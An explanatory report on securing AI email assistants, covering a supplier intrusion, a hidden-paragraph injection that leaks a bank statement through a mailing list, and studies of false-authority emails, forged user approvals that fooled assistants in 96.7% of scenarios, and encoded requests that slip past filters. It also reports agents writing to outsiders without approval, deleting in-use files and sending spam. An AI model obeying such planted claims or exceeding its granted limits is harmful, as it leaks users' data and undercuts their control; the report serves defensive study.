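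AI can also speed up repairs by reproducing a fault, drafting a patch and running the tests, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the patch breaks something else. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* says that security teams that work from a spreadsheet and a weekly meeting are unlikely to keep up, and suggests automating part of the work under human supervision. It also recommends OpenSSF Scorecard, which scores open-source components on signs of good maintenance, such as signed releases and active maintainers.

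Defenders have one advantage over attackers, because they can search their own code for faults before releasing it. But they have to deal with every serious fault, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose an assistant depends on 300 software packages, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious unpatched fault on a given day. The chance that none of them has such a fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

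### The intrusion through Anthropic's suppliers

Some of the software that an operator depends on is separate from its AI system. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, revealed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic used. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours.

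Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had affected only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. The company also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside product. If so, the 12 hours reflect weakness in a supplier's product more than in Anthropic's own code.

A Chinese account based on The Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more detail. The systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, its AI systems' code or the model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

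Cathedral, which worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, calls its findings a warning to American companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Both companies had a commercial interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that the researchers had found a significant problem. He considers outside applications connected to company systems a risk for everyone, but thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

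In these accounts, the route into Anthropic did not depend on deceiving a model. The email assistant's operator could be exposed in the same way. If support staff paste users' complaints into an outside ticketing product, and some complaints include the emails in question, a thief can steal those emails from that product without using the assistant. Least privilege therefore has to cover the supplier's product as well as the agent.

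### When a rule permits the harm

A system can also fail when all its code works as intended. Suppose the operator enforces the rule from its safety case, so the assistant needs approval to send private mail to any address the user hasn't written to before. The user has often written to their neighbourhood association's mailing list. The list publishes every message in a public archive, where the stranger found the user's address.

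The stranger now changes the white paragraph in the delivery notice, so that it asks the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to the association:

1. The model follows the paragraph and writes a call to the mail tool, with the mailing list as the recipient.
2. The code looks for the address among those the user has written to, and finds it.
3. The mail tool sends the statement.
4. The list's software delivers it to 300 neighbours and adds it to the public archive, where the stranger reads it.

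The rule allowed the assistant's action, even though the action had an effect the operator meant to prevent. The operator meant "people the user would trust with this message", but the code checks for "addresses the user has written to". A proof that the code follows the rule would still be valid, and the claim in the safety case would still be true, because the statement went to a known address. The 3,000 test injections would also have missed the problem if the testers counted only messages to unknown addresses as failures.

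The operator could require approval for every message to a mailing list. But the code can't always identify a list from its address, and an ordinary address may automatically forward mail to someone else. FIDES's confidentiality rule requires every recipient to have the right to read the data, which comes closer to what the operator meant. To apply it here, the software would need to identify the readers of a public archive.

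*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives shorter examples of the same gap. One agent deletes files that are still in use because they match the word "old", and another sends spam because its goal is to maximise "email responses". Both cause harm without an attacker, but an attacker who notices such a gap can exploit it.

These gaps become harder to find as a system grows, because a tool that is harmless alone can be harmful when used after another. An assistant with 12 tools has 132 ordered pairs in which one tool's output could feed another, and a thirteenth tool adds 24 more. Someone has to identify the dangerous pairs before writing rules against them.

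### Limits that nobody wrote down

Users also leave gaps in their instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured the effect in 100 invented office scenarios. In each, a colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and made two requests. The agent had permission to carry out the internal request, such as updating a tracker. The person it worked for had not approved the other, which involved writing to the outside contact, for instance to confirm a commitment to a vendor.

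In one version, the principal described only what the agent was allowed to do. In the other, the principal added that the agent needed the principal's approval to communicate with outsiders. The table shows how often each model wrote to the outsider anyway.

| Model | Limit left unwritten | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

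One added instruction prevented most of the failures, so operators can gain a lot by asking users what the assistant must not do. The models also differ widely in the first column. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both respected the limit once it was stated, but Claude was much better at inferring it.

Seeing a user's ordinary requests can partly make up for the lack of a written limit. In another test, with 300 scenarios, a user delegated one type of work and the agent later received a request outside it. Without any history, the three models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After the models had seen one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. They still carried out more than 90% of the requests they were supposed to carry out.

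Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who influences an agent's early interactions could teach it to assume much broader permissions. Operators can state more limits, but an agent with too many may refuse useful work.

### Two emails that look the same

Even perfect rules would not help an assistant that cannot check whether they apply to a case. Suppose an email from Ben's account asks for a contract and says that the user agreed to this on the phone. The assistant should send the contract if the call took place, but not if someone has taken over Ben's account and invented the call. The mailbox contains no record of the call in either case, so the assistant cannot use it to tell which happened.

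Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no assistant can avoid both possible errors here. Let o be everything the assistant can observe when it decides, including the email, its memory, the earlier conversation and the results of any checks. Let p be the probability that it sends the contract after observing o. Because o is the same in the honest case and the hostile one, p must also be the same. So

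Pr(act | hostile) = p

Pr(block | legitimate) = 1 − p

and therefore

Pr(act | hostile) + Pr(block | legitimate) = p + (1 − p) = 1

If p is 0.3, the assistant sends the contract in 30% of the hostile cases and refuses 70% of the legitimate requests. Lowering p to 0.1 reduces the thefts to 10% but raises the refusals to 90%. The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is always 50% or more. If the assistant makes the same decision every time, one of them is 100%. Better reasoning would not help, because nothing in o distinguishes the hostile cases from the legitimate ones.

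A value between 0 and 1 is also less safe than it looks. If p is 0.3 and the assistant decides independently each time, an attacker who sends ten such emails has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Nor does an intermediate value minimise the average damage. Let h be the share of these look-alike requests that are hostile, H the harm from obeying a hostile one and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. The average cost per request is

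h · p · H + (1 − h)(1 − p) · C

This harm changes linearly with p, so it is lowest at one of the two extremes, where the assistant always refuses or always acts. If one request in 100 is hostile, always refusing does less harm whenever a theft is more than 99 times as harmful as a blocked request. That may well be true for a confidential contract, but probably isn't for confirming a lunch. An operator can therefore choose a different default for each kind of action.

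The same difficulty arises when the assistant knows who is asking and has to judge whether the action would help the user. An email might ask it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. The user would want a quick reply if that is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to get the assistant to act.

### How well false context works

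To test whether existing detectors could recognise false claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One email claimed that a person or policy had already authorised the assistant to act, while the other made a neutral request, such as saying that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither contained the usual phrases of prompt injection.

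They ran two of Meta's detectors on all 8,400 emails and measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with a false claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

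The test's design partly explains the result. The detectors check for suspicious wording, which the researchers had left out, and they were given only the email, not the user's request. A detector given both might do better. But no detector can determine from the email alone whether a policy exists or a manager gave permission.

Training against planted instructions did not solve the problem either. The SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B had sent more unrequested replies to ordinary emails than the original model, and it also sent more to emails with false claims (88.2% against 54.0%). Neither model sent anything when tested on a separate collection of 4,300 injections written by people, but the original model warned the user about 89.8% of them and the trained model about only 54.6%. An operator that relies on such warnings to notice attacks could receive many fewer warnings after switching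 to the trained model.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an attacker that could improve its emails to an email assistant running on the same model. After each round, a judge reported how the assistant had interpreted the email's claim. The user had authorised the assistant only to read. The attacker had three separate series of up to 15 rounds for each of 150 scenarios.

The attacker got the assistant to send an email in 145 scenarios (96.7%), while the original, unoptimised emails succeeded in only one (0.67%). The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and the assistant treated that message as the user's own words.

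The test conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to act without asking the user, and any email the assistant sent counted as a successful attack, even if it leaked nothing. But a real attacker may not need feedback from the target. When the researchers sent the most effective attack emails unchanged to other models, the attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

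In a second version of the attack, the attacker had to persuade the assistant with arguments instead of forged messages. This rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure cautiously because the attacker sometimes broke the restriction and claimed that the user had agreed.

These results are often closer to a failure to check than to the impossibility in the theorem. The harness can look in the user's sent mail for a message supposedly from the user, and a forgery usually would not be there. The assistant in the experiment could not do this, and no similar check exists for Ben's phone call.

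### What separates the honest case from the hostile one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem applies only when a legitimate case and a feasible attack produce exactly the same observation. The theorem does not prove that every deployment has such a pair. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm determines what is appropriate.

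Verification can separate the two cases by changing what the system observes. A cryptographic signature can show which account or device a message came from, a company database can show whether a manager approved a refund, and the user can say whether the phone call took place. If a trustworthy check gives different results in the two cases, the theorem no longer applies to that pair.

Suppose 1,000 emails claim that the user has already approved something, and the claim is true in 990 of them. An assistant that can't check the claims and obeys them with probability p = 0.3 would block 693 honest requests and obey three hostile ones. If the harness can search the user's sent mail, it finds the approval for 900 of the honest requests and finds that nine of the hostile ones quote a message the user never sent. The remaining 91 requests, 90 honest and one hostile, depend on phone calls or conversations.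 The assistant can ask the user about these, and it makes no errors if the user remembers correctly.

However, each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing new circumstances. A signature doesn't help if the attacker controls Ben's real account, and a database helps only if people record their approvals in it. If the assistant asks the user too often, the user may stop reading the questions. For these reasons, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unresolvable cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, although the proof doesn't establish this.

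An operator can also narrow the task. The theorem applies only if the action would be appropriate in some case, and for some products it never would be. If an assistant's only job is to summarise mail, no true claim in an email could make sending a contract appropriate, so the operator can set p to zero for sending and lose nothing.

The full email assistant has many such cases because its users want it to respond to what other people write. An operator can have fewer of them by accepting authority only from certain sources. CapLite, for example, takes recipients and amounts only from what the user wrote, so a claim about a phone call cannot supply them. Such a rule still makes one of the theorem's two errors, because it blocks true claims along with false ones. That may be acceptable for payments, since legitimate payment instructions should seldom depend on an unexpected email.

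### Limits on filtering and real attackers

Whether a request is harmful may depend on the behaviour of a program it contains, and by Rice's theorem, no filter can determine that correctly for every program. A filter can still refuse code that it can't analyse. If the harness stops every program after a minute, software can also check what a program will do by first running it for a minute in a sealed environment with the same inputs.

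Filters are also limited because they usually have less computing power than the models they protect, since operators want them to be small and fast. An attacker could in principle encode a request so that the model has enough computing power to decode it but the filter does not. The filter would then detect only meaningless text, while the model could recover the request and answer it.

Deployed systems have several defenses against this attack. A filter can block text that it cannot read, which causes little disruption in a product where users write ordinary messages. Classifiers that check the model's answer or its activations may also catch the request once the model has decoded it. The disguise may also make the model less capable, but the attack from May 2026 shows that operators can't rely on this.

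Both limits are worst-case results. They show that a filter must fail on some input, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how often ordinary attackers find one. Attackers have seldom needed elaborate inputs. Injections that read like routine business got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, so the weaknesses of particular filters have mattered far more in practice than the theoretical limits.

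The theorem about identical cases is much closer to real attacks, because exploiting it takes no special mathematics or computing power. A single false sentence about a phone call can be enough, and fraudsters have long used such sentences on people. But the attacker needs to know about the victim. A stranger who sends a delivery notice to 5,000 people doesn't know which of them spoke to a colleague called Ben this week, or which contract they discussed. A thief who has taken over Ben's account can read about both in Ben's mail and then write a request that Ben might have sent.
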